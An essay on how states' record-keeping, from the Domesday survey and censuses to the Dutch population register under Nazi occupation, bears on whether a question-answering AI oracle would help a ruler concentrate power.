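# What the history of state record-keeping shows about AI oracles and the concentration of power

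## Legibility, AI oracles and the terms of the comparison

States record the names, addresses, land and income of the people they govern, and some also record their opinions. Over the centuries, governments have expanded these records through land surveys, censuses, population registers, secret police files and, most recently, digital surveillance. Each expansion changed how rulers could help or coerce their subjects, since the same register can help officials pay pensions and find conscripts.

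Artificial intelligence may bring a further change of this kind. People who study AI governance worry about power concentration, meaning a shift of control to one person or small group that others can no longer check or reverse. Machines that act, such as armed drones, could clearly contribute to that. An AI oracle, by contrast, is a highly capable AI system that only answers questions. A ruler who had one would be in roughly the position of a ruler with a new census, who knows more than before but has no more soldiers. The history of record-keeping offers some evidence about how much such knowledge adds to a ruler's power.

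### Legibility

Legibility is the degree to which a state can observe, record and act on the people, land and activity it governs. The term comes from *Seeing Like a State* by the political scientist James C. Scott (1998), who came to regard legibility as a central problem of statecraft. In a passage quoted in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024), Scott describes premodern governments as "partially blind" and says they knew little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings, whereabouts or even identity. Some officials wanted better information. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban proposed an annual census to Louis XIV, so that the king could review the condition of the whole realm in an hour from his own office.

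Fixed surnames are a simple example. In a village where everyone knows everyone, "Thomas up by the mill" identifies one man, and if he moves, people will call him something else. A tax collector from the capital can do little with such a name. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott distinguished local naming, which suits knowledgeable locals, from state naming, which has to guide an official "stranger" who applies one standard across many places. An inherited surname lets that stranger match a man to last year's tax roll, and the man's son to the father's debts.

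Land maps do the same for fields. Villagers may share a plot in ways that change with the season, with one family taking the crop and everybody's animals grazing the stubble. A cadastral map, which shows plots and their taxable owners, cannot record such an arrangement. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott compared such records to abridged maps that cover only the slice of society that interested the official. He added that, with state power behind them, they can remake much of what they depict. Once courts and tax offices go by the map, the person it lists as the owner becomes the owner. In a comment on Cato Unbound (2010), the political theorist Jacob T. Levy stressed that planners actively reshape society so that they can know it, and that they often succeed well enough for their administrative purposes.

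Such records also leave things out, as Scott illustrates with German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony were alarmed by a growing shortage of wood and wanted to know what their forests would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot with boxes of colour-coded nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They tagged every tree, then subtracted the leftover nails from the number they had started with to get an inventory. Mathematicians calculated the timber in a standard tree of each size, and foresters could use the resulting tables to estimate the growth and yield of a whole forest. The tables did not record fodder, thatch, medicinal bark or the villagers' grazing.

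Foresters then planted forests to fit the tables, often with a single species in straight rows. The first crop, which might take eighty years to mature, grew very well. The second grew much worse, and the damage took about a century to become clear. Peasants had lost the use of the forest long before that. They had local practical knowledge of it, which people build up by living and working in one place and which seldom gets into a table. That knowledge may not have let any of them foresee the second crop's failure. But an AI system given only the tables would start with the same gaps in its knowledge as the foresters, however well it reasoned.

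Abundant digital data narrow such gaps but do not close them. Rinehart grants that user data can accurately predict political opinions and other sensitive traits. Yet he cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which 27 percent of Facebook users felt that the platform's advertising categories misrepresented them, and another 11 percent had no category. Those figures concern one advertising product in 2019, so they are poor evidence of what a far stronger system could infer from the same data.

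Legibility can protect people as well as endanger them. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott on Cato Unbound, used a late Roman example to argue that a state cannot protect localities and people it cannot see. He added that a legible society is also exposed to the state's fits of "ideological terror", and suggested that legibility and liberty may vary independently.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

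The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, supplied a vocabulary for this. Despotic power is the range of things a state elite can do without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry its decisions out across the territory. Mann's image for the first is the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and have her wish, provided the person is at hand. Once out of her sight, people in most historical empires were fairly safe from her. A modern democracy has the opposite combination. Its leaders cannot behead anyone on a whim, but the tax office can take its share of almost everybody's wages before they arrive. Crossing the two dimensions gives four types of state:

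| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Egypt, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, approximately) |

Records belong mainly to the infrastructural side of Mann's distinction. He says the modern state's powers include the ability to store a mass of information about everyone and recall it immediately. Later scholars use the term "information capacity" for a state's institutional ability to collect, store and process facts about its population and territory. In *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, Alston and Carugati trace the idea of legibility back to Mann's distinction and treat legibility as a component of state capacity. They also think it tends to rise and not fall back.

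Mann argues that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall trend. If he is right, better records increase a state's infrastructural power (left to right in the table) without necessarily increasing its despotic power (top to bottom). But he adds that a state with more infrastructural power makes more binding rules, which makes despotic power over individuals and marginal groups more likely, even in a democracy. He also suspected that despotic power had weakened the infrastructural power of the Nazi and Soviet regimes, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as thoroughly as Britain did.

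An oracle's effect on the concentration of power depends largely on whether it would only extend a ruler's reach or also free the ruler from having to negotiate. Rulers have bargained with landlords, clerks and officers partly because those people knew things the rulers did not, and partly because they carried out the rulers' orders. An oracle would not remove the need for people to carry out orders.

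### What an AI oracle is

The AI oracle began as a safety proposal. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined it as a way to contain an AI system much more intelligent than people, which might otherwise steer the future by flawed goals. The paper's Oracle AI "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the oracle with three other designs: genies, sovereigns and tools. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range objectives. A tool, unlike either, is not directed at goals. Even a pocket calculator is an oracle for arithmetic, but this section is about an oracle that could answer questions on nearly anything.

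The contrasting kind of system is now usually called agentic AI, which plans and carries out actions towards a goal, such as running code or sending messages. The two kinds differ in what they do but may be similar inside, since on Bostrom's account an oracle might be a mere tool or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Whether an oracle would be safe, or would stay an oracle for long, is disputed. The comparison with state records assumes that it does stay one and that it answers honestly, so that the danger lies with the person asking. *Superintelligence 15* notes the same danger in the book: an oracle might be misused even if it works as intended. An answer can also be a plan, so a ruler who is not allowed to let the machine act can ask it for a blueprint and give that to subordinates.

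Rulers could use an oracle in two ways. They could ask about individuals, such as which officers are likely to defect, who wrote a pamphlet, or where a deserter's relatives live. Without records about those people, even a brilliant system would be guessing. Rulers could also ask for strategic advice, such as in what order to replace the judges or how to divide an opposition coalition. General knowledge of politics and a few facts about the situation might be enough for that. The history of state records, such as censuses and police archives, bears directly on the first use but much less on the second, for which the nearest precedent is the clever minister.

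### The five stages from facts to power

A state turns facts about people into power over them in five stages: collecting, recording, interpreting, deciding and acting. The German forest survey is a small example of all five. Beckmann's assistants collected the facts by walking the plot, and the count of nails was the record. Foresters interpreted the count as an amount of timber and revenue. An official could then decide which stand to fell, and a crew felled it.

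An oracle works at the third stage, interpreting the records it is given, and its answers can inform the ruler's decision at the fourth. It does not collect information by counting trees or questioning neighbours. It also cannot arrest people, so the ruler still needs police who are willing to do so.

The value of an oracle therefore depends on which stage was holding the ruler back, so this is what to look for in each historical case. A system that read everything would remove the obstacle where officials had collected far more than they could read. It would help much less where the information had never reached the files or was false, and least where the ruler knew whom to arrest but lacked the men to do it.

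*Seeing Like a Data Structure*, a 2024 essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, applies Scott's argument to AI and observes that people now delegate to software the work of making things legible. The result is approximate and may not be legible to the person in charge. A ruler who could not follow how an AI oracle reached an answer would have to trust it, much as earlier rulers trusted their advisers. The essay predicts that such systems will fail as Scott's planners did, but this argument rests on analogy, and steady improvement in the systems could weaken it.

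### The identification problem

Some facts are hard to collect because people hide them. Rulers who want to stay in power need to know who wants them gone, but people who fear punishment don't say. This identification problem affects whether a regime can practise selective repression, which means punishing chosen individuals, or has to repress whole groups and areas and risk making enemies of people who had been indifferent.

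The economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observed that dictators cannot use force or money to find out whether their people genuinely worship them. The Greek cities that held musical contests gave every available prize to the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. Their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe drew a general dilemma from such cases, which is that the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about what they think, and so the more reason the ruler has to be afraid.

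Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, checked that reasoning with a mathematical model. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither the ruler nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public signal, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers, and an unpopular one gets them with a probability *q* that rises with repression. If both sides began by giving the ruler a probability *p* of being popular, then after hearing cheers they should believe it with probability

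*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If *p* is 40 percent, for example, cheers raise the estimate to about 87 percent in a mild regime where *q* is 10 percent, but only to about 43 percent in a harsh one where *q* is 90 percent.

But repression also makes it cheaper to call out the security forces, which are already on the payroll, so Gehlbach and colleagues accept only part of Wintrobe's conclusion. In the mildest regimes the opposition believes the cheers and stays at home, so there is no dilemma. The ruler of a very repressive regime mobilises every time, whether or not it is necessary. In between, if the ruler was unlikely enough to be popular to begin with, the ruler risks trusting the cheers, while the opposition acts on the chance that they are false. Nicolae Ceauşescu took that risk and lost in Bucharest in December 1989, when a crowd that his own party had assembled began to jeer him, and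 he was dead within four days. The dilemma thus depends partly on what the opposition believes, and an oracle that gave only the ruler accurate information would leave the opposition guessing as before.

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, looked at the same concealment from the citizen's side. He called it preference falsification: conveying in public a preference that differs from the one held in private. In his model each person's private view *x* lies between 0, the government's programme, and 1, the opposition's. *S* is the share of public support that the person expects the opposition to have. The two choices are then worth

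- for siding with the government: *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)
- for siding with the opposition: *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

Here *f* and *F* are the social rewards each camp offers, which grow with its size, and *N* is the satisfaction of being true to oneself. Many people would change sides at some level of *S*, which is lower for those who dislike the government more.

Open opposition can spread abruptly. Suppose ten people all detest the regime. The two boldest will each speak out if one other person does, the next needs to see two others, the next three, and so on up to nine. Nobody speaks, and the regime looks solid. If one of the two boldest then becomes just angry enough to go first, the other follows, then the third person, and soon all ten are speaking out. The police could have correctly recorded all ten private opinions and still had no warning, because the outcome depended on how many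 others each person was waiting for.

Kuran's main evidence is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy ended, the CIA concluded in a study that the Shah's position was very secure. The Soviet Union supported him until his last few weeks. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would put it down. Poor police work therefore cannot fully explain the failure to foresee the revolution, since even the man with the best view of the opposition misjudged it. However, Kuran deliberately studied only revolutions that nobody anticipated, so his cases cannot show how often rulers foresee a revolt and quietly prevent it.

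### What the comparison can and cannot show

Past cases can show mechanisms and the conditions under which they worked. For example, a register made for one purpose served another once different people controlled the building where it was kept, and reports to superiors became useless when officials were afraid to send bad news. There is reason to expect a mechanism to recur if an oracle would leave its conditions in place, but the old outcome is a weak guide if the oracle would change them, as it plainly would where the obstacle was a shortage of people to read the records.

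Six cases are far too few to estimate probabilities from, and no past ruler had a system that could interpret records better than any human staff. Hindsight also distorts how we read the cases. Kuran argues that historians of revolution have systematically overestimated what participants could have known, because later events make earlier signs stand out. The same must be true of anyone who reads an archive knowing how the regime used it. The cases are also famous mostly because something terrible or remarkable came of the records. Any estimate of how often good records lead to disaster would have to include the many registers that clerks kept for decades and used for taxes and pensions without a disaster.

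## Land surveys, censuses and the bargain over taxes

Most of those uneventful registers existed to raise money. To tax people, officials need to know who owns what, and the owners, who know best, have good reason not to tell them. Some historians and political scientists think this gave taxpayers leverage, because a ruler who needed their help had to offer something in return. If so, a new register could strengthen taxpayers as well as the ruler.

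### The Domesday survey

At midwinter 1085, nineteen years after seizing England, William the Conqueror met his council at Gloucester and launched a survey of most of the kingdom. His followers had taken over nearly all the great estates. Baxter and Lewis's *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086* calls this the "most comprehensive elite takeover" in England's recorded history. Many of William's followers held land on doubtful authority.

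William's officials already had lists for the geld, a land tax assessed in units called hides. For nearly everything else they depended on the landholders. Commissioners asked the same questions about each manor: who had held it before the conquest and who held it now, how many ploughs, mills, slaves and free men it had, what it was worth, and whether it could yield more. Baxter (2020), in *How and why was Domesday made?*, pictures each baron (a lord who held land directly from the king) arriving for his appointment with men carrying documents and notched tally sticks. He would go from one scribe's desk to the next until all his manors were recorded on parchment.

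A second group of commissioners, chosen because they were strangers to the shires they visited, then checked the draft at crowded meetings of the shire courts. Jurors, about half of them English and half French, testified under oath about who held what. The terms of the survey called for the priest, the reeve (the manor's manager) and six villagers from every settlement. Domesday Book records more than 5,000 settlements, so tens of thousands of people may have taken part.

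There is little sign of open resistance to the survey. The monk who wrote up these years in the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle thought it shameful that not one ox, cow or pig escaped the record. But a baron could forfeit a manor he failed to account for, so the barons took part. Their disputes were usually over title. A surviving record for Devon, Cornwall and Somerset lists 408 entries of contested property, and about 60 percent concern land held without the king's authority, often with no rival claimant. The commissioners generally wrote down the testimony and left the judgment for later. But the abbot of Tavistock lost the manor of Werrington during the survey because English jurors testified that it had not belonged to the abbey in King Edward's day, and the abbey did not get it back for ten years.

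Baxter thinks the barons cooperated because the survey also gave them an excellent chance to secure their holdings. He calls it a great *conuentio*, or agreement, between the king and his barons. On 1 August 1086 the important landholders swore loyalty to William at Salisbury, possibly as the climax of the survey.

The crown got an inventory of its own estates, worth about £17,800 a year or roughly a fifth of all the landed wealth in Domesday Book, so the treasury could work out what each estate manager owed. The crown also got a list of every baron's land and its value. When a baron died, the king could charge the heir for taking over the estate, or keep the income while the heir was a child. Payments of this kind and similar ones from the church made up about a third of the income of William's son, Henry I, in 1130. Baxter argues that William also meant to reassess the geld, though other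 historians have denied this. There is no clear evidence that anyone reassessed it after William died in 1087.

Peasants had no share in this agreement. The geld exempted the land that barons kept in their own hands, so subtenants and peasants paid it. In the south-western shires, collectors already had 85 percent of the money due by Easter 1086. According to the Chronicle, William rented his own manors to the highest bidder and "did not care how sinfully the reeves had got it from poor men". Domesday is good evidence that a ruler had to bargain for information, but he bargained with the people who could have caused him trouble.

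### Measuring what states know

Political scientists have tried to find out whether states that know more about their people also govern them differently. The difficulty is to measure a state's knowledge across many countries, and one ingenious solution uses mistakes about age. People who have no birth record tend to give a round number when a census-taker asks how old they are, and a census-taker with nothing to check it against writes it down. The Myers index measures how far reported ages pile up on favoured final digits. In its usual form it is

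*M* = ½ Σ |*s*<sub>*d*</sub> − 10|

where *s*<sub>*d*</sub> is the percentage of people whose reported age ends in the digit *d*, after an adjustment for the greater number of young people, and the sum runs over all ten digits. If every digit is equally common, *M* is 0. If 25 percent of ages end in 0, 20 percent end in 5 and the rest spread evenly, *M* is 25, which means that at least a quarter of the population gave an age with the wrong ending.

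Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, linked census accuracy to the presence of the state. According to the study notes in Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, their 2017 article used 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012 and found that countries with more accurate age records were better at taxation and at providing public goods. The measure is inexpensive and hard to fake, but it may reflect things other than the state's presence. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari, who re-examined rounded ages in the Italian census of 1871, point out that economic historians treat the same errors as a sign of poor numeracy, while scholars in other fields attribute them to culture or the state. A country with better schools would probably have both more accurate age records and higher tax revenue, regardless of how much its officials knew.

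*The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2019) tracks whether each of 85 states had a regular and reliable census, statistical yearbooks, a civil register, a population register and a statistical agency from 1789 onwards. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to treat each institution as an exam question and infer a state's "information capacity" from the ones it had. Extensions of the right to vote were associated with higher information capacity, but greater political competition was not. The link with voting rights counts somewhat against the view that record-keeping is mainly a tool of autocrats. It does not show that records empowered voters, because a state that gives more people the vote has to list them, and new voters may demand services that need registers.

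*Cadasters and Economic Growth* (D'Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson, 2023) traces state-run land registers in 159 countries over the last thousand years. A register's score can fall over time. In slides on the scoring method, Nistotskaya and D'Arcy give Myanmar's British-built register full marks until 1952 but only 0.25 out of 1 since then, because it has gone out of date. States rarely abandon their registers, but the Ottoman empire did so around 1600 and Cambodia did under the Khmer Rouge.

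*State First, Then Democracy* (D'Arcy and Nistotskaya, 2015) uses land records to test whether it matters if a country builds a capable state before it becomes a democracy. It argues that people will vote for taxes to pay for schools and roads only if they expect their neighbours to pay as well, which requires a state that already knows what everyone owns. Countries that had good land records before they became democracies later provided public goods better. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer) uses statistics from many countries and the histories of Argentina and Chile, and finds that states' information capacity contributed to their capacity to tax. None of these studies could assign registers to countries at random, so their evidence that knowledge and taxation tend to grow together is stronger than their evidence for why.

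### Why a ruler might have to bargain

The bargaining argument supplies a possible reason. It starts from the fact that searching every barn is expensive, so rulers commonly ask owners to report their own property. Officials in Song China were doing this on a huge scale in William's lifetime, and had recorded some 35 million acres in the north of the empire by 1085. An owner who receives such a request can comply or hide something. Let *t* be the tax on the property, *p* the chance that officials would discover it without the owner's help, and *F* what the owner would then have to pay, penalty included. Hiding it costs *pF* on average. If being on the register is worth *b* to the owner, complying is the better choice when

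*b* ≥ *t* − *pF*

Suppose the tax is 10 shillings, and people who hide from it have a 20 percent chance of being discovered and having to pay 30 shillings in total. Hiding costs them 6 shillings on average, so the ruler has to make registration worth at least 4 shillings to them. The benefit might be a secure title, a school place or a say in how the money is spent. If the chance of discovery rises to a third, the ruler doesn't have to offer anything. Domesday's jurors raised the chance of discovery, because a baron could not easily lie about a manor in front of the villagers who ploughed it. An AI oracle might raise it too.

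Taxpayers can also gain leverage by refusing to pay, even when the ruler knows what they have. In the classic accounts of early modern Europe, wars forced kings to ask for taxes repeatedly, their subjects resisted, and the kings made concessions. English taxpayers' refusals helped cause the fiscal crises that came before the revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the crown. The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis has objected that such accounts make taxation sound too much like a contract and understate the coercion in it.

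Tanzania offers a modern test of the trade in information. In 1966 the government made birth registration compulsory in the major towns, which had about 5 percent of the population but a much larger share of the taxable wealth. The reform raised the share of people with a birth certificate by about 6 percentage points among those born within ten years of the change in the towns and surrounding districts. Overall, 13 percent of this sample had a certificate. Fewer people complied where local taxes were higher, and more complied where there were secondary schools, which could require pupils to have a certificate.

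Among people who registered because of the reform, having a certificate increased access to secondary school, university and pensions. It made no difference to primary schooling, which the state could do little to restrict. It also seems to have made them more likely to pay tax to the central government, though that estimate comes from a small survey. These people were about three times as likely as the rest of the sample to have a parent with a university education. The estimates assume that, without the reform, registration would have followed the same trend in the towns as in the surrounding countryside. If that is right, the Tanzanian state's bargain was mostly with the better-off, much as William's had been.

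### A randomised tax campaign in Kananga

In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel (2020) tested the other half of the argument, the exchange of taxes for a say in government, with an experiment in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015 its province lost a diamond-rich territory when boundaries were redrawn, and the finance minister said revenue fell by 40 percent. The governor turned to the property tax, which the government had never tried to collect from ordinary households.

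The government randomly chose 253 of 431 neighbourhoods for its collectors to visit in 2016, and the other 178 were to follow a year later. Insecurity then kept the survey teams out of one part of the city, and the main analysis covers 356 neighbourhoods. Collectors went door to door, entered each owner in a register and wrote a tax number on the wall or door. They asked for payment on the spot, about $2 for most households, or roughly a day's income. The campaign increased registration by 79 percentage points and raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent.

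Early in 2017 the government held five town hall meetings. Survey respondents in both groups of neighbourhoods received invitations, as well as a form for evaluating the government anonymously, which they had to take to a locked box in the city centre. Attending a meeting or submitting a form cost people about a day's household income in fares and lost time. Those in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to do at least one of the two, an increase of 31 percent. This participation came an average of eight months after the tax visit, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

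Within the taxed neighbourhoods, people on the register were more likely to take part, but those who had paid were no more likely to do so than those who had not, and 86 percent of participants had paid nothing. Participation therefore does not seem to have come from people feeling entitled to something in return for paying. At the meetings, about a third of the comments explicitly tied taxes to better government. One speaker asked why the people of Lukonga should pay when their roads were in such a terrible state.

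Weigel considers bargaining the most likely explanation, but notes that some people who had already paid also participated, although they could no longer threaten to withhold payment. The collectors' visits may also have persuaded residents that the government was now capable enough to be worth petitioning. Residents did come to believe that it knew more about them and raised more money. Yet participation was no higher among people who lived next to a taxed neighbourhood, or among households that collectors visited repeatedly. One would expect it to be higher in both groups if the campaign had worked mainly by advertising the state's strength.

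The experiment measured what citizens demanded, but not whether they got it. The authorities in Congo had cancelled the national elections of 2016 and 2017, so Kananga's residents had few ways to press their demands. The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) adds that many citizens were being asked for the tax for the first time, and that the effect might wear off as they get used to it. Weigel also suggests that governments may foresee the reaction and prefer duties on trade or consumption, which people notice less. A ruler with revenue from oil, diamonds or a busy port can sometimes avoid the bargain with taxpayers altogether.

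Kananga's government did not have to bargain with householders to compile its tax register. Collectors recorded most households within months, but nearly nine in ten owners still did not pay. The law provided for fines and a court summons, but officials rarely used them against householders. The cost of enforcement protected these taxpayers, and that cost would have been the same if the government had known the contents of every house.

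### Registration as a source of rights

Some people want the state to record them. The historians Keith Breckenridge and Simon Szreter, who edited *Registration and Recognition* (2012), argue that registration is a way of recognising people as able to make claims, as well as a means of control. They draw partly on England, where in 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, ordered every parish to record its baptisms, marriages and burials. Many people suspected a new tax, but the books stayed in the parishes, and an entry could help people prove their age, marriage or descent in an inheritance dispute.

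The entries became more useful after the poor laws of 1598 and 1601, which made each parish responsible for its own poor. A labourer who fell ill could use the register as evidence of belonging to the parish and having a claim on its relief. The same entry could also help overseers in another parish send the labourer away. Even so, the poor gained from these records in a way they never had from Domesday, because a law attached a benefit to being listed and the register was within walking distance. Landowners have a similar private use for land registers, which D'Arcy and colleagues credit with making land cheaper to buy and sell.

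### Flight, evasion and classification

People who expected no such benefit often stayed away from the record-keepers. Writing appeared in Uruk, in Mesopotamia, around 3300 BCE, and scribes trained by the temples and the state used it to track people and what they did. Alston and Carugati report that the first evidence of resistance dates from nearly a thousand years later, when people moved to more remote areas to escape taxes, forced labour and conscription. Such flight can limit what a ruler dares to demand, but those who leave give up any say in how the ruler governs.

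Evasion was easier where the state was weak. Before Tanzania's 1965 election, so many people feared that registering to vote would lead to a tax bill that the vice-president publicly promised it would not. Registration stayed low, and even recently fewer than a fifth of Tanzanians had a birth certificate. The promise was hard to believe because officials could easily have broken it later. Any ruler who offers a benefit in exchange for information has this problem, because the information stays on file after the benefit ends.

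Colonial governments could often impose their categories without offering anything in return. In the 1930s Belgian administrators in Rwanda issued identity cards that fixed each holder as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa, and in 1994 killers at roadblocks used such cards to pick out Tutsi. The University of Oxford's *Who Wrote the Domesday Book?* (2025), which introduces a book by Baxter and two colleagues, relates Domesday to the domination of conquered societies through systematic statistics. The survey recorded English families' loss of land to Normans.

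### Where the obstacle lay

For William, collecting the facts was the hardest of the five stages from facts to power. Recording and interpreting them went quickly. Baxter estimates that a dozen scribes could have written the first draft for the five south-western shires in about a month. About twenty scribes then rearranged the draft by baron instead of by district and added up the totals. The whole survey took less than seven months. A machine that read perfectly could have saved some of the scribes' time, but the barons would still have had to bring their tally sticks and the villagers would still have had to come to court.

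Kananga's collectors could count houses themselves, but they could not learn from a list of houses who had money to spare. DRG Links' *Increasing fiscal capacity* describes another experiment in a Congolese city, in which local chiefs collected the property tax in place of state agents. The chiefs raised compliance by 3.3 percentage points more than the agents did, because they knew which of their neighbours were most able and willing to pay.

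## The Dutch population register under German occupation

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850, and by the late 1930s these gave the home address of almost everyone in the country. When Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940, it could use both the registers and the officials who ran them. Five years later, nearly three-quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews were dead, a far larger share than in Belgium or France. Many historians have argued that the registers were part of the reason, but this has been hard to prove.

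### The register and the identity card

A population register is updated throughout a person's life, unlike a census, which counts people on one day. Dutch residents had to tell the town hall whenever they moved house or married. Clerks first recorded these changes in bound address books, then on loose family cards and, from 1938, on a separate card for each person. The registers commonly listed religion too.

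*The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (Methorst and Lentz, 1936) described a population register as a collection of "paper people" that could give the authorities any information they wanted about the real ones. H. W. Methorst ran the national statistical office, and J. L. Lentz was an inspector of the population registers. Their aims were ordinary. In 1938 Methorst described a system that would follow everyone "from cradle to grave", simplify municipal administration and assist social research (quoted in Seltzer and Anderson, 2001, *The Dark Side of Numbers*).

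Lentz later became head of the inspectorate, and under the occupation he designed an identity card for everyone aged 15 or over. It had a photograph, a fingerprint and a background pattern in purple ink that disappeared under a quartz lamp. *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd*, an article in the Dutch digital library DBNL, reports that German experts thought it much better protected against forgery than Germany's own card. Each card also had a number linking it to the registers. According to the Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*, this let ordinary policemen detect almost perfect forgeries if they checked thoroughly.

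### The order to register

The occupiers first planned to compile a list of Jews from the municipal registers. Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*, explains why they gave up the idea. Lentz told them that the cards showed only whether a person belonged to a Jewish congregation. The Nazi definition of a Jew depended on grandparents, and tracing those through older registers would take years. In January 1941 the Germans therefore ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to fill in a form and return it to the municipality. Much of the ancestry was already on file, but there were too few people to read it. An AI oracle with access to the old registers might have produced the list without requiring anyone to fill in a form.

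Almost everyone complied. The occupiers offered nothing in return, but many Jews assumed that officials could easily find the same facts in government records or in the congregations' membership lists, and that their neighbours and colleagues knew anyway. Refusing seemed risky and pointless. People in early 1941 also could not have foreseen what the list would be used for.

Lentz wrote the instructions and checked the returns. He sent corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that submitted forms, most often because a mayor had forgotten to initial a date. Tammes found no municipality that sabotaged the work. By late August 1941 the central register in The Hague had 160,820 entries, of which the Germans classed 140,552 as Jews and the rest as half-Jews or quarter-Jews. Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, urged every branch of the administration, police and judiciary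 to use the register. He pointed out that its close ties to the ordinary Dutch registers would keep it up to date.

Town hall clerks marked the cards of Jews with a J and a metal clip. In the first half of 1942, the German security police had municipalities draw up new lists with current addresses. The first train left the transit camp at Westerbork for Auschwitz on 15 July.

Statistical work on the forms did further harm. The first count recorded 18,886 Jews married to non-Jews. Lentz's office thought this figure unreliable because people had often misunderstood the questions. In September 1942, when such marriages had become grounds for exemption from deportation, the Germans made these couples declare themselves again. Only about 9,500 people had done so by the end of November. Tammes suggests that, without the earlier count, thousands more Jews might have qualified for exemption.

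### The map, the arrests and the attack on the registry

In May 1941 Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map of where the city's Jews lived. The German history-teaching website Lernen aus der Geschichte links it to plans for a ghetto, for which municipal officials had already counted the Jewish residents. Scott used the map in *Seeing Like a State* as an example of legibility used for murder. The map showed districts, not individual addresses. Tammes argues that it was so deadly because the Amsterdam police also had the addresses and, under a collaborating chief, took thousands of Jews from their homes in the evenings.

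On 27 March 1943, nine members of a resistance group, most of them in police uniform, entered the Amsterdam registry. The group forged identity cards and wanted to destroy the records that could expose the forgeries. They sedated the guards and left them in the zoo next door. Then they emptied the filing cabinets, poured benzene over the papers and set off explosives. Sympathetic firemen deliberately arrived late and then used a great deal of water to damage more of the records.

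The fire destroyed only 15 percent of the records. TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* explains that many cards survived because they were packed tightly in their cabinets, though water ruined a few thousand documents. The indirect effects may have been more useful. Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* says that the archive was unusable for a long time, and that officials in touch with the resistance used the confusion to insert false entries. The Germans shot twelve people for their part in the attack.

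Even a complete fire would have come late, because deportations had begun eight months earlier. It would also have left intact the card index that typists had copied from the registration forms for the German office in charge of deportations. The Royal Air Force bombed Lentz's headquarters in The Hague in April 1944 and destroyed most of the original forms, but the last big round-ups in Amsterdam had taken place more than six months earlier.

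In *Surviving the Holocaust*, Tammes (2017) compared the Amsterdam registration list of 77,238 Jews, which officials had probably finished in May 1941, with post-war lists of the dead. He matched entries by date of birth and the first two letters of the first name and surname. Of the 76,916 people he could trace, 57,133 (74.3 percent) had died as victims of the persecution. Leaving out about 1,000 people who probably died of natural causes raises the figure to 75.3 percent. Because the survivor lists are very incomplete, Tammes identified most survivors only by their absence from the lists of the dead, so the true death rate could be slightly higher.

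### How much the register mattered

The three western countries had very different outcomes:

| | Jewish population | Share killed | Occupation regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | 140,000 | 73% | Civilian, dominated by the Nazi Party and SS |
| **Belgium** | 66,000 | 40% | Military |
| **France** | 320,000 | 25% | Military in the north, with a French government at Vichy |

*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) sets out and disputes an argument that the Dutch historian J. C. H. Blom made in 1989. Blom attributed the low rate of Jewish survival in the Netherlands mainly to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, above all its nearly complete registration of the population and its hard-to-forge identity cards. He thought Belgium and France had poorer registers because their people had a tradition of evading the government. He also thought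 geography played a part, since the Netherlands was crowded, had little forest to hide in, and bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea.

But Belgium and France also registered their Jews. Antwerp hired forty extra clerks to do this and copied changes of address into its Jewish register every day. In July 1942 French police used lists of names and addresses to arrest almost 13,000 people in and around Paris. Church leaders then protested, the United States applied pressure, and in September the Vichy government stopped the mass arrests. Germany had thirty trains ready for October and could not use any of them. The lists were as good as in July, but the Germans had too few policemen of their own to act on them.

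That account comes from *General Introduction Part II*, which the historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller wrote for the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI). They attribute much of the Dutch death rate to the German security police, who had more freedom to act than in Belgium or France and used deception to keep people at their legal addresses. Belgium's Jews went into hiding early, after violent public round-ups in the summer of 1942, and organised hiding networks formed there about eight months sooner than in the Netherlands.

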